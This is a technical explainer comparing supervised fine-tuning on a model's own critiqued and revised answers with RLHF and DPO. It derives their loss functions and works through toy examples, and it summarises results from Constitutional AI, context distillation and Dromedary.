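# Aligning language models by fine-tuning on their own revised answers, compared with RLHF and DPO

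## What do supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO each train a model to do?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large collection of text. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Alignment is the part of this work that brings the model's behaviour into line with what people want.

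Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to produce answers that score well under a second model, which developers have trained to predict which answers people prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same kind of human judgements without the scoring model. In their original forms, all three methods relied on people to write or compare answers, but a model can do this work instead. For example, it can draft an answer, criticise it and rewrite it under written instructions, and developers can then run ordinary SFT on the rewritten text. How well this replaces human comparisons depends partly on the quality of the rewrites and partly on how SFT differs from RLHF and DPO in what it can do with them. Much of that difference can be worked out exactly from the methods' loss functions (the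 quantities that training minimises).

### Next-token prediction

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

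Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before token $t$. To write an answer, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different answers, each with its own probability. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy, which is why the symbol is $\pi$. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) treat the text so far as the state and the choice of the next token as the action.

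Pretraining adjusts $\theta$ to make the next token of real documents as probable as possible. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, distinguishes this stage, which builds a base model, from post-training, which changes how that model behaves. Lambert (2025; version of November 2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a model of each kind the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, produces "George W. Bush" and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009. This output reads like a plausible piece of a web page, which is what pretraining rewards. The post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

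*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) called the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The most direct remedy is to show the model prompts together with good answers and carry on training. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of such pairs, the SFT loss is

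$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset. This is the pretraining loss on different text. As Lambert notes, the main change is masking: the loss skips the prompt's tokens, so that the model learns to write answers and does not learn to predict users' questions.

The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the people or models that wrote the targets. If the writers answered a certain prompt one way 70% of the time, the ideal SFT model does too. The loss doesn't measure whether a target is good, or how much worse another answer would have been. According to Srivastava and Aggarwal, SFT can teach factual reliability or safety only to the extent that the training answers contain them, because the loss is an indirect proxy for the quality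 of a whole answer.

Loss on held-out answers can be a loose proxy for quality, because it can get worse while people's ratings of the model's answers improve. Ouyang and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model of the time, on about 13,000 prompts with answers from hired labellers. The loss began to get worse after one pass through the data, but they trained for 16 passes because the ratings kept improving.

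### RLHF, as InstructGPT used it

Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one, so RLHF collects comparisons between answers. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI established the standard recipe with InstructGPT, which they built in three stages. The first was the SFT stage just described.

In the second stage, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, each recording that the labeller preferred one answer $y_w$ to another answer $y_l$. The team used about 40 contractors for its labelling and 33,000 prompts at this stage. Two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, so the comparisons were noisy.

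To turn noisy verdicts into a number, RLHF borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. A reward model is a language model whose output layer developers have replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$. Training fits that number to the comparisons by minimising

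$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Reward models predict human preferences only roughly. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labellers whose judgements were not in the training data, the models predicted the preferred answer about 70% of the time.

The third stage trains the language model itself to score well. Left unchecked, this would push the model towards whatever strange text happens to get a high number, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

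$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from $\pi_\theta$, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is only accurate near the kind of text it was trained on, and without the penalty the model being trained can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

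A score cannot simply be differentiated through randomly drawn tokens, so RLHF uses reinforcement learning, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and the software subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. The update then makes tokens more likely in answers that score better than expected and less likely in those that score worse, and PPO limits how far any one batch can shift the model. InstructGPT's third stage used 31,000 prompts and needed no human labels beyond those used to train the reward model.

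The recipe became famous because labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. Recipes have since become more elaborate. Lambert describes 2026 pipelines that begin with general SFT, train separate specialists with more SFT and a great deal of reinforcement learning, and then merge the specialists into one model by training it on its own outputs, with the specialists as teachers. In such pipelines, SFT and reinforcement learning are usually consecutive stages rather than alternatives.

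### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

RLHF in this form uses several networks and generates new text throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a little algebra removes the need for both the reward model and reinforcement learning. The derivation has four steps.

It begins with the best possible policy under the KL-penalised objective. For one prompt and any reward $r$, that policy is

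$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each probability under $\pi^*$ is the starting probability multiplied by an exponential of the response's reward, then divided by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Writing the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is optimal.

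The formula is no use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. So the second step turns it round. Write $\rho^*(x,y)$ for the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is how many times likelier the optimal policy makes an answer than the reference model does. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \rho^*(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

Any reward can thus be read off from the policy that is optimal for it. Third, the Bradley–Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels. The last step puts this difference into the reward-model loss and writes the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ where $\pi^*$ stood, so that $\rho^*$ becomes $\rho_\theta = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

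$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\rho_\theta(x,y_w)}{\rho_\theta(x,y_l)}\right)$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the language model used as its own reward model. The implicit reward is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y)$. Training requires a dataset of comparisons and the log-probabilities of the compared answers under two models, but it doesn't require generating text.

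In the 2023 experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. For example, when GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, it preferred DPO's summary to the human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. According to Lambert, several later comparisons, some of which controlled for the data, found that DPO did slightly worse than reinforcement learning.

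### Three answers to one prompt

To compare the targets of the three methods, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the KL weight $\beta$ is 0.5.

The RLHF optimum follows from the formula for $\pi^*$. The multipliers $e^{r/\beta}$ are $e^2 \approx 7.39$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and 1. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these and dividing by the total gives 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. SFT does not use the rewards. It moves the model towards the response frequencies of whoever wrote its targets. Suppose they are decent writers who produce A, B and C with frequencies 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05.

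| Answer | Reward | Starting probability | RLHF and DPO optimum | SFT optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The KL penalty keeps RLHF from training the model to always answer A. A model that did so would earn a reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the starting model would be 1.61, which at $\beta = 0.5$ leaves a net score of 0.20. The starting model scores 0.45, and the optimum scores 0.57. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 weakens the penalty, and the optimum then gives A a probability of about 98%.

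SFT ends with a higher average reward than RLHF here, 0.83 against 0.69, entirely because of which answers the writers favoured. If they had favoured C, SFT would have trained the model to favour C just as closely. The case for SFT on revised answers therefore depends largely on the reviser.

DPO reaches the RLHF optimum if the comparisons are complete and follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under these rewards, A beats B in 62% of comparisons, B beats C in 62%, and A beats C in 73%. The DPO loss is then lowest when the implicit rewards differ by exactly 0.5 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 1 between A and C. This happens when the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. Training has then multiplied the ratio of A's probability to B's by $e$, and the ratio of B's to C's by the same factor.

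In real preference data, a pair of answers often has only one recorded verdict. If the only record is that A beat B, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the ratio of A's probability to B's grows, so there is no finite optimum. A separate reward model fitted to that one verdict would have no finite optimum either. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Fisch and colleagues in which DPO's implicit rewards tended towards infinity and even preferred answers ended with almost no probability.

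Yang and colleagues also object to the derivation itself, arguing that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the reference model does not favor the less preferred answer too strongly in any pair. Specifically, $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$ must exceed $-(r_w - r_l)/\beta$. The example meets this condition, though only narrowly for A and B, where the left side is −0.92 and the limit is −1. If the starting probabilities of A and B had been 0.15 and 0.55, the condition would have failed, and the RLHF optimum would still have put B ahead of A, although people prefer A.

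The objection seems right about the danger but claims too much about the equivalence. With complete Bradley–Terry comparisons, DPO's loss is lowest at the RLHF optimum whether or not the condition holds, so both methods would leave B ahead in the altered example. The condition marks the point beyond which a falling DPO loss no longer guarantees that the model ranks answers as people do, because the loss only measures improvement over the reference model, and a model can improve on a bad ranking without correcting it.

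RLHF and DPO can also produce different results for more ordinary reasons. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces the differences to two sources. The first is that real networks cannot represent every reward or every policy, and either method can do better depending on whether a network represents the reward or the policy badly. The second is that data are finite. In a constructed case where only a few features matter to the reward, RLHF recovers a good reward model from significantly fewer samples than DPO.

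### Which answers each method pushes down

The optimum says where training would end. Since training usually stops well before that, the direction of each step matters too, and it comes from the gradient. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets the SFT gradient beside the plain policy gradient in one notation. With the KL penalty and DPO added, and written as the direction in which each method moves the model, they are:

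- SFT: $\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$
- RLHF: $\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - \beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$
- DPO: $\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))\,(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x))\big]$

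The term $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the change of parameters that makes answer $y$ more likely. In SFT its weight is always plus one, so each step makes a target answer more likely, and other answers lose probability only because the total must stay at one. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) makes this point in its analysis of training on pairs of better and worse code. In RLHF the weight is the penalised reward minus a baseline $b$, the expected score, so an answer that scores below $b$ gets a negative weight. DPO puts a minus sign in front of the rejected answer's term. The factor in front of DPO's bracket is close to one when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and close to zero when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without this factor can wreck the model's text.

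In the three-answer example, imagine a model with one adjustable score per answer, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. At the very first step the average push on each score is:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| RLHF | +0.110 | +0.025 | −0.135 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally often | +0.06 | 0 | −0.06 |

The sizes can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the learning rate rescales them. SFT lowers B and C equally because the writers produce each of them 25 percentage points less often than the model does, even though B is a fair answer and C a bad one. RLHF slightly raises B, whose reward is just above the starting average of 0.45, and lowers C. DPO initially leaves B unchanged because B beats C as often as it loses to A. RLHF and DPO give the model information about how bad an answer is, but SFT does so only if how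 often the writers produce each answer happens to reflect it.

The negative signal can have an unwanted side effect, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the "squeezing effect". Pushing down an already improbable answer frees very little probability, and most of that goes to the answer the model already rated most likely, which may be neither the preferred nor the rejected one. The toy model doesn't show this effect because the two pushes of a DPO step cancel for all other answers. In a real network, the preferred and rejected answers diverge after a few words, so the pushes then act in different contexts and no longer cancel. The same study found that, at the same learning rate, the model's confidence in most answers decayed much faster under DPO than under SFT.

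DPO can make even the preferred answer less probable. Its loss depends on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, which can widen while both fall if the rejected one falls further. Lambert calls this preference displacement and says its exact practical impact is not well known. SFT has no counterpart, because its loss can fall only if the targets become more probable.

### Whose text the model trains on

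The gradients also differ in the distribution under each $\mathbb{E}$. RLHF averages over answers the model has just written, $y\sim\pi_\theta$, which makes it on-policy. SFT averages over a fixed dataset, which is off-policy whenever the text came from a person, another model, an earlier version of the same model, or the same model under a different prompt.

DPO falls between SFT and RLHF in how closely its training data match the model's own outputs. In the procedure of Rafailov and colleagues (2023), the reference model writes both answers in each pair before labellers compare them, so the data start on-policy and become off-policy as the model changes. Many developers instead use public comparisons of other models' answers, which are off-policy from the start. For that case, the paper recommends first running SFT on the preferred answers, which makes the reference model's outputs more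 like the answers in the data. Online variants of DPO collect new pairs during training.

Off-policy text matters for SFT because the loss pushes hardest on targets to which the model gives low probability. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite the SFT gradient as a policy gradient. The implied reward is $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the target and zero for every other answer, so a less likely target gets a larger weight. For a single token, the push on the target's score is one minus its current probability, so it is 0.05 for a token that the model gives 95% and 0.99 for one that it gives 1%. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, blame such improbable targets for unstable training and poor generalisation. As part of their remedy, they replace a few persistently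 unlikely targets with answers that the model generated itself.

By this reasoning, an answer that a model has rewritten under extra instructions is off-policy, but probably much less so than a stranger's prose.

### Pass/fail filtering

SFT on a model's own text can come even closer to reinforcement learning. In filtered SFT, the model writes many answers, a test marks each as pass or fail, and the model is fine-tuned only on the passes. With a reward $R$ of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and no KL penalty or baseline, the policy gradient is $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$. Only passes contribute to this gradient, and each contributes exactly the SFT term, so the first step of filtered SFT after sampling is a policy gradient step.

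After that step the samples belong to an older version of the model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the identity weakens to an inequality. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves it, following Qin and Springenberg. The expected reward of the current model, computed from old samples, is the average of $R\,\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Applying this to the ratio gives

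$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[R\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The right-hand side is the SFT objective on the passing answers. Increasing it raises a lower bound on the expected reward, but the bound equals the expected reward only before the model has been updated. Sampling new answers from the updated model after each round makes them equal again. STaR (2022) and ReST (2023) follow this pattern of generating, filtering and fine-tuning. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that discarding the failures gives the objective an upper bound, which makes training stable, whereas negative examples in old data can make a model fail catastrophically.

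In the three-answer example, suppose A and B pass the filter and C fails. The surviving samples contain A and B in their original proportion of two to five, so SFT on them leads to probabilities of 0.29 for A, 0.71 for B and 0 for C. The model learns nothing from the filter about A being better than B, and its average reward of 0.64 stays below RLHF's 0.69. A stricter test that only A passes would fix this case. On a harder prompt, where no sampled answer passes, filtering leaves nothing to train on, while a rewriting step can still produce a target.

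## How does a model turn its own answers into training data?

The model drafts an answer, then criticises and rewrites it according to written principles. Developers keep only the prompt and the final answer and run SFT on that pair. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic developed the best-known version of this procedure to make a helpful assistant less harmful, and called their list of principles a constitution. Other researchers had already experimented with models that criticise their own output, using methods that Bai and colleagues describe as very similar to theirs.

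### One prompt through every step

Bai and colleagues gave their model a demonstration in which a user asks what the anomalous perihelion precession of Mercury is and how physicists explain it. (The perihelion is the point of an orbit nearest the Sun, and precession is the slow drift of that point around the Sun.) The demonstration includes a draft answer, a critique and a revision.

The draft correctly describes the fixed ellipse that Newton's theory predicts for a planet and the slow shift of Mercury's real orbit. It hedges the ellipse with "if I remember correctly" but includes three errors with no hedge. It dates the measurements to the 1600s, but Urbain Le Verrier reported the anomaly in 1859. It gives the extra force term from general relativity as falling off with the fifth power of distance, when the correct power is the fourth. It also cites a "Chern-Simons index theorem", which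 the calculation does not involve.

Next, the software appends a critique request to the conversation, in this case about whether the answer is truthful and appropriately confident. In its critique, the model writes that the ellipse deserved more confidence, that the date and the exponent are doubtful, and that the theorem is "probably just wrong".

The software then appends a request to revise the answer with less confidence in doubtful claims and more in likely ones. The revised answer states the ellipse plainly, dates the measurements to at least a century ago, says only that the extra term is smaller than Newton's and decays faster, and omits the theorem. It also introduces a small confusion by attributing part of the precession to Newtonian effects. The pull of the other planets does cause most of Mercury's total precession, but the "anomalous" precession is the part that Newtonian effects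 don't explain.

Developers can stop here or repeat the cycle by asking the model to critique and revise the revised answer under a new principle. A principle about crime or sexism should not change an answer about physics. Bai and colleagues included this case in two of the five demonstrations they gave their model, where the critique contains no objections and the revision repeats the draft word for word.

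An optional filter then discards poor results. For instance, comparing the answer with a reference text might reveal the confusion about Newtonian effects. The software then deletes the draft, the critique, the requests and the demonstrations, leaving the user's question and the final answer as a single training pair. Because this pair doesn't contain the wrong date or the spurious theorem, SFT on it lowers their probability only indirectly.

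In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) instruct the reviser not to refer to the initial answer, for example by apologizing for a mistake in it, because the final answer has to make sense to a reader who has seen only the prompt. They also ask for each critique to contain a short rationale and a list of required changes, and they tell the reviser to act only on that critique.

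### The supervised stage of Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI has a supervised stage, which produces a model called SL-CAI, and a later reinforcement-learning stage. The supervised stage began with a model that Bai and colleagues had trained by RLHF to be helpful, with no training against harm. They gave it red-team prompts, which people or models write to provoke harmful answers, and had it revise each of its answers four times. To preserve helpfulness, they also included its unrevised answers to ordinary requests in the training data.

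| | Red-team prompts | Helpfulness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 42,496 | 135,296 |
| Generated by a pretrained model | 140,335 | 0 |
| Total prompts | 182,831 | 135,296 |
| Training answers per prompt | 4 revisions | 2 unrevised samples |
| Total training answers | 731,324 | 270,592 |

Revisions made up about 73% of the roughly one million training answers. The paper's overview mentions fine-tuning on the final revisions, but its method section specifies the revisions from all four steps. Each red-team prompt therefore had four different target answers, the first of which had been revised only once.

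Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on this mixture for one epoch (one pass through the data), using a constant learning rate half that of pretraining and batches of 1,024 sequences. Because they started from a pretrained model rather than the helpful RLHF model that had written the answers, the phrase "its own answers" is slightly loose. The fine-tuned model learned both helpfulness and caution from text written by a related model trained with RLHF.

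The constitution for this stage had 16 principles, each consisting of a critique request and a matching revision request. Many are general instructions to remove harmful, unethical or illegal content. Others cover narrower topics, such as gender bias, help with crimes and suitability for young children. One is an instruction to answer as a sensitive friend or therapist would. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in an ad hoc way for research.

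At every revision step, the software drew one of the 16 principles at random, independently of earlier draws. Any given principle was applied to only about 23% of the red-team prompts, and about a third of the prompts had at least one principle repeated. No answer was revised under every principle in the constitution, but the trained model could still learn from all of them, because each was used in roughly 46,000 revisions across the dataset.

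The five demonstrations solved a practical problem. Without them, the model sometimes lost track of its role and wrote a critique when the software had asked for a revision, or the reverse. Four of the demonstrations concern harm, and the Mercury question is the fifth. The helpful model produced its drafts, critiques and revisions at a sampling temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities as they are. (A lower temperature favours the likeliest tokens.)

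When crowdworkers compared the finished models, SL-CAI was less harmful but also less helpful than the helpful RLHF model.

The same procedure works on a much smaller scale. Bell and colleagues used 2,000 prompts designed to elicit unsafe behaviour, about 1% of the original number. For each prompt, an instruction-tuned Mistral model drafted, criticised and revised one answer under a randomly chosen principle. They then fine-tuned the corresponding base model on the revisions for one epoch and applied DPO. They asked for the "best safe answer" in the first draft, whereas the original procedure accepted whatever the helpful model drafted and relied on the revisions to make it safe.

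### More revisions, more principles, no critique

Bai and colleagues varied three parts of their method and scored the rewritten texts with reward models fitted to human comparisons. The results therefore describe the training data, and only indirectly the model trained on it.

The harmlessness score rose with each of the four revisions, as did a combined score for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the score for helpfulness alone fell. Some of that fall is due to the prompts, which ask for harmful help that a good revision withholds. Bai and colleagues warn that reward models become less reliable at high scores, such as those of the later revisions. After reading samples, they judged that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that the benefit of further revisions was less obvious.

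One of their published examples shows how later rounds can drift. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the draft offers tips. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks and assistance programmes. The second critique calls this answer "perfect", and the second revision barely changes it. The third adds a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique says that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, apparently because the software had drawn the principle about children. Nothing in the question suggests that a child is involved. The last revision no longer mentions that theft is illegal and ends by advising respect for others. Each change follows from its request, but the final answer is hardly better than the first revision and is less informative.

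Increasing the number of principles did not raise the harmlessness score. Bai and colleagues valued a larger set because it should make the answers more varied, which helps the later reinforcement-learning stage explore. The evidence for that variety is thin. They report it as a finding in a figure caption, but in the main text they say only that they expected it and had not studied it quantitatively.

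With small models, revisions that followed a critique scored higher than revisions requested directly. With large models, the difference was negligible, though it always slightly favoured the critique. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even from the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts.

This makes sense if a large model gets most of what it needs from the draft and the revision request, which already names the kind of content to remove. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they may make the model's reasoning more transparent. That reason looks weak for large models, because a critique is poor evidence of why the text changed if the revision comes out much the same without it.

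### Training a model to behave as if it had read a prompt

The idea of removing instructions before training is older than Constitutional AI. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called it context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They found that a model behaved better when given a prompt of fourteen sample conversations, about 4,600 words, with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. But the prompt took up part of the limited text the model could process at once, and it required extra computation at every use.

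Fine-tuning on the fourteen conversations would have had a different effect from putting them in the prompt. Fine-tuning on a text makes the model more likely to produce similar text, whereas putting the text in the prompt changes how the model continues from it. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model given the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on the list learns to count but does not start its next text with 64.

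Context distillation trains for that change directly. With $C$ for the prompt, $\pi_0$ for the original model and $z$ for ordinary text, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CD}}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(z\mid C)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(z)\big)$$

The model without the prompt learns to give each token the probability that the original model gave it with the prompt. Askell and colleagues used existing text, half from pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, so no model had to write an answer. At every position, they stored the prompted 52-billion-parameter model's 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities, then trained models of all sizes to match those probabilities.

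Distillation reduced toxic output about as much as the prompt did. People who talked to both the prompted and distilled models preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues regard as weak evidence that distillation makes the model slightly worse.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the method to answers that the model writes itself. A "teacher" copy of the model reads detailed instructions, may reason in a scratch-pad, and gives an answer. A "student" copy then learns to produce only the final answer from a minimal prompt. Critique and revision fit this scheme, with the draft and critique as the scratch-pad and the revised answer as the final answer.

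On ten language tasks, answers were scored by how much they overlapped with reference answers. The teacher, which was given instructions, scored 43.4. Without instructions, the student scored 9.0 before distillation and 34.7 after it, closing about three-quarters of the gap.

The experiments on addition are closer to the problem of learning from revisions, because the student had to answer without writing the intermediate steps. A small teacher model added numbers of up to eight digits with 93% accuracy when it wrote out its working. Distillation raised the student's accuracy without written working from 0 to 95%. But when Snell and colleagues trained a much larger general-purpose model on addition mixed with many other tasks, accuracy without working only rose from 1% to 17%. A student trained without the intermediate text has to learn a shortcut to the same result, and its training may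 not be enough to learn one.

### Dromedary's principles in the prompt

A model can also follow principles while it writes its first draft. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) used this approach to build an assistant called Dromedary from LLaMA-65b, a pretrained model with no earlier alignment training. They first had the model generate about 367,000 prompts. The model then answered each one with 16 principles and five worked examples in its context, which together took up about 1,800 tokens.

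The examples taught the model to pick the relevant principles in written "internal thoughts" before answering. In one example, a user asks who is the US president in 2025. The internal thoughts give 2021 as the end of the model's knowledge and list the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge as relevant. The answer then explains this limit and names the president as of 2021.

Sun and colleagues filtered out low-quality answers, which left 258,878 prompt-answer pairs, or about 71% of the prompts. They then removed the principles, examples and internal thoughts, and fine-tuned the original LLaMA model for one epoch on the prompts and answers. They count fewer than 300 lines of human-written material in the whole process.

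The resulting model tended to answer too briefly, so the researchers gave it a prompt that encouraged longer answers and collected 358,777 of them. They then went back to the original LLaMA model and fine-tuned it on those answers, without the prompt. On a test of common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 57% to 61%. Accuracy at choosing the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers fell from 85% to 83%. The retrained model also picked up side effects of the prompt.

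Sun and colleagues compare the method behind their model, Dromedary, with Constitutional AI. Dromedary selects the relevant rules itself and needs no earlier RLHF, but all the rules must fit in its prompt at once. Constitutional AI's critique and revision can use a much longer constitution because each step needs only one principle, but the model must already follow instructions well enough to criticise and rewrite its answers. Developers can also keep the principles in the prompt permanently, as a template in *Reflect* (2026) does.

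Dromedary did better on alignment benchmarks than the original model with the principles in its prompt. Sun and colleagues attribute this to generalisation from direct training on good answers. The filter may also explain the result, since Dromedary learned only from answers that passed it.

### The reviser as the training target

All these methods train a model to match an answer distribution that some longer process produces. For critique and revision, call the prompt $x$, the draft $d$, the principle $p$, the critique $c$ and the revised answer $y$, and let $\pi_0$ be the model that writes all three texts. After one round, the probability of a particular revised answer is

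$$q(y\mid x) = \sum_{p,\,d,\,c} P(p)\;\pi_0(d\mid x)\;\pi_0(c\mid x,d,p)\;\pi_0(y\mid x,d,c,p)$$

The sum runs over every principle, draft and critique that could have led to $y$, each weighted by its probability. *OpenRFT* (2024) gives a sum of the same form for models that write reasoning steps before an answer. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) use a simpler sum in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, averaging only over the instructions they add to a prompt.

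The SFT loss on revised answers then splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[H\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The entropy $H$ measures how varied the revised answers are, and training cannot change it. Perfect training would reduce the KL divergence to zero. The model would then answer from the prompt alone as the reviser does after reading a draft, a principle and a critique.

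Unlike the RLHF penalty, this KL divergence averages over the reviser's answers, so the student has to give some probability to everything the reviser writes, including mistakes. Filtering and sampling settings both change the target. For example, Sun and colleagues sampled Dromedary's training answers at a temperature of 0.5, which concentrated the target on the model's more likely answers.

The earlier example, in which answers A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, illustrates the averaging. Suppose the reviser keeps A 90% of the time and changes it to B 10% of the time. It changes B to A 60% of the time and keeps it 40% of the time. It changes C to A 30% of the time, changes it to B 60% of the time, and keeps it 10% of the time.

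| Text | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| First revisions | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| Second revisions | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| After very many revisions | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.93 |

SFT on the first revisions would ideally give a model that earns 0.77 with a single answer. SFT on both rounds, as Bai and colleagues did with their four rounds, would give 0.82 here, because the weaker first revisions in the mixture pull the result down.

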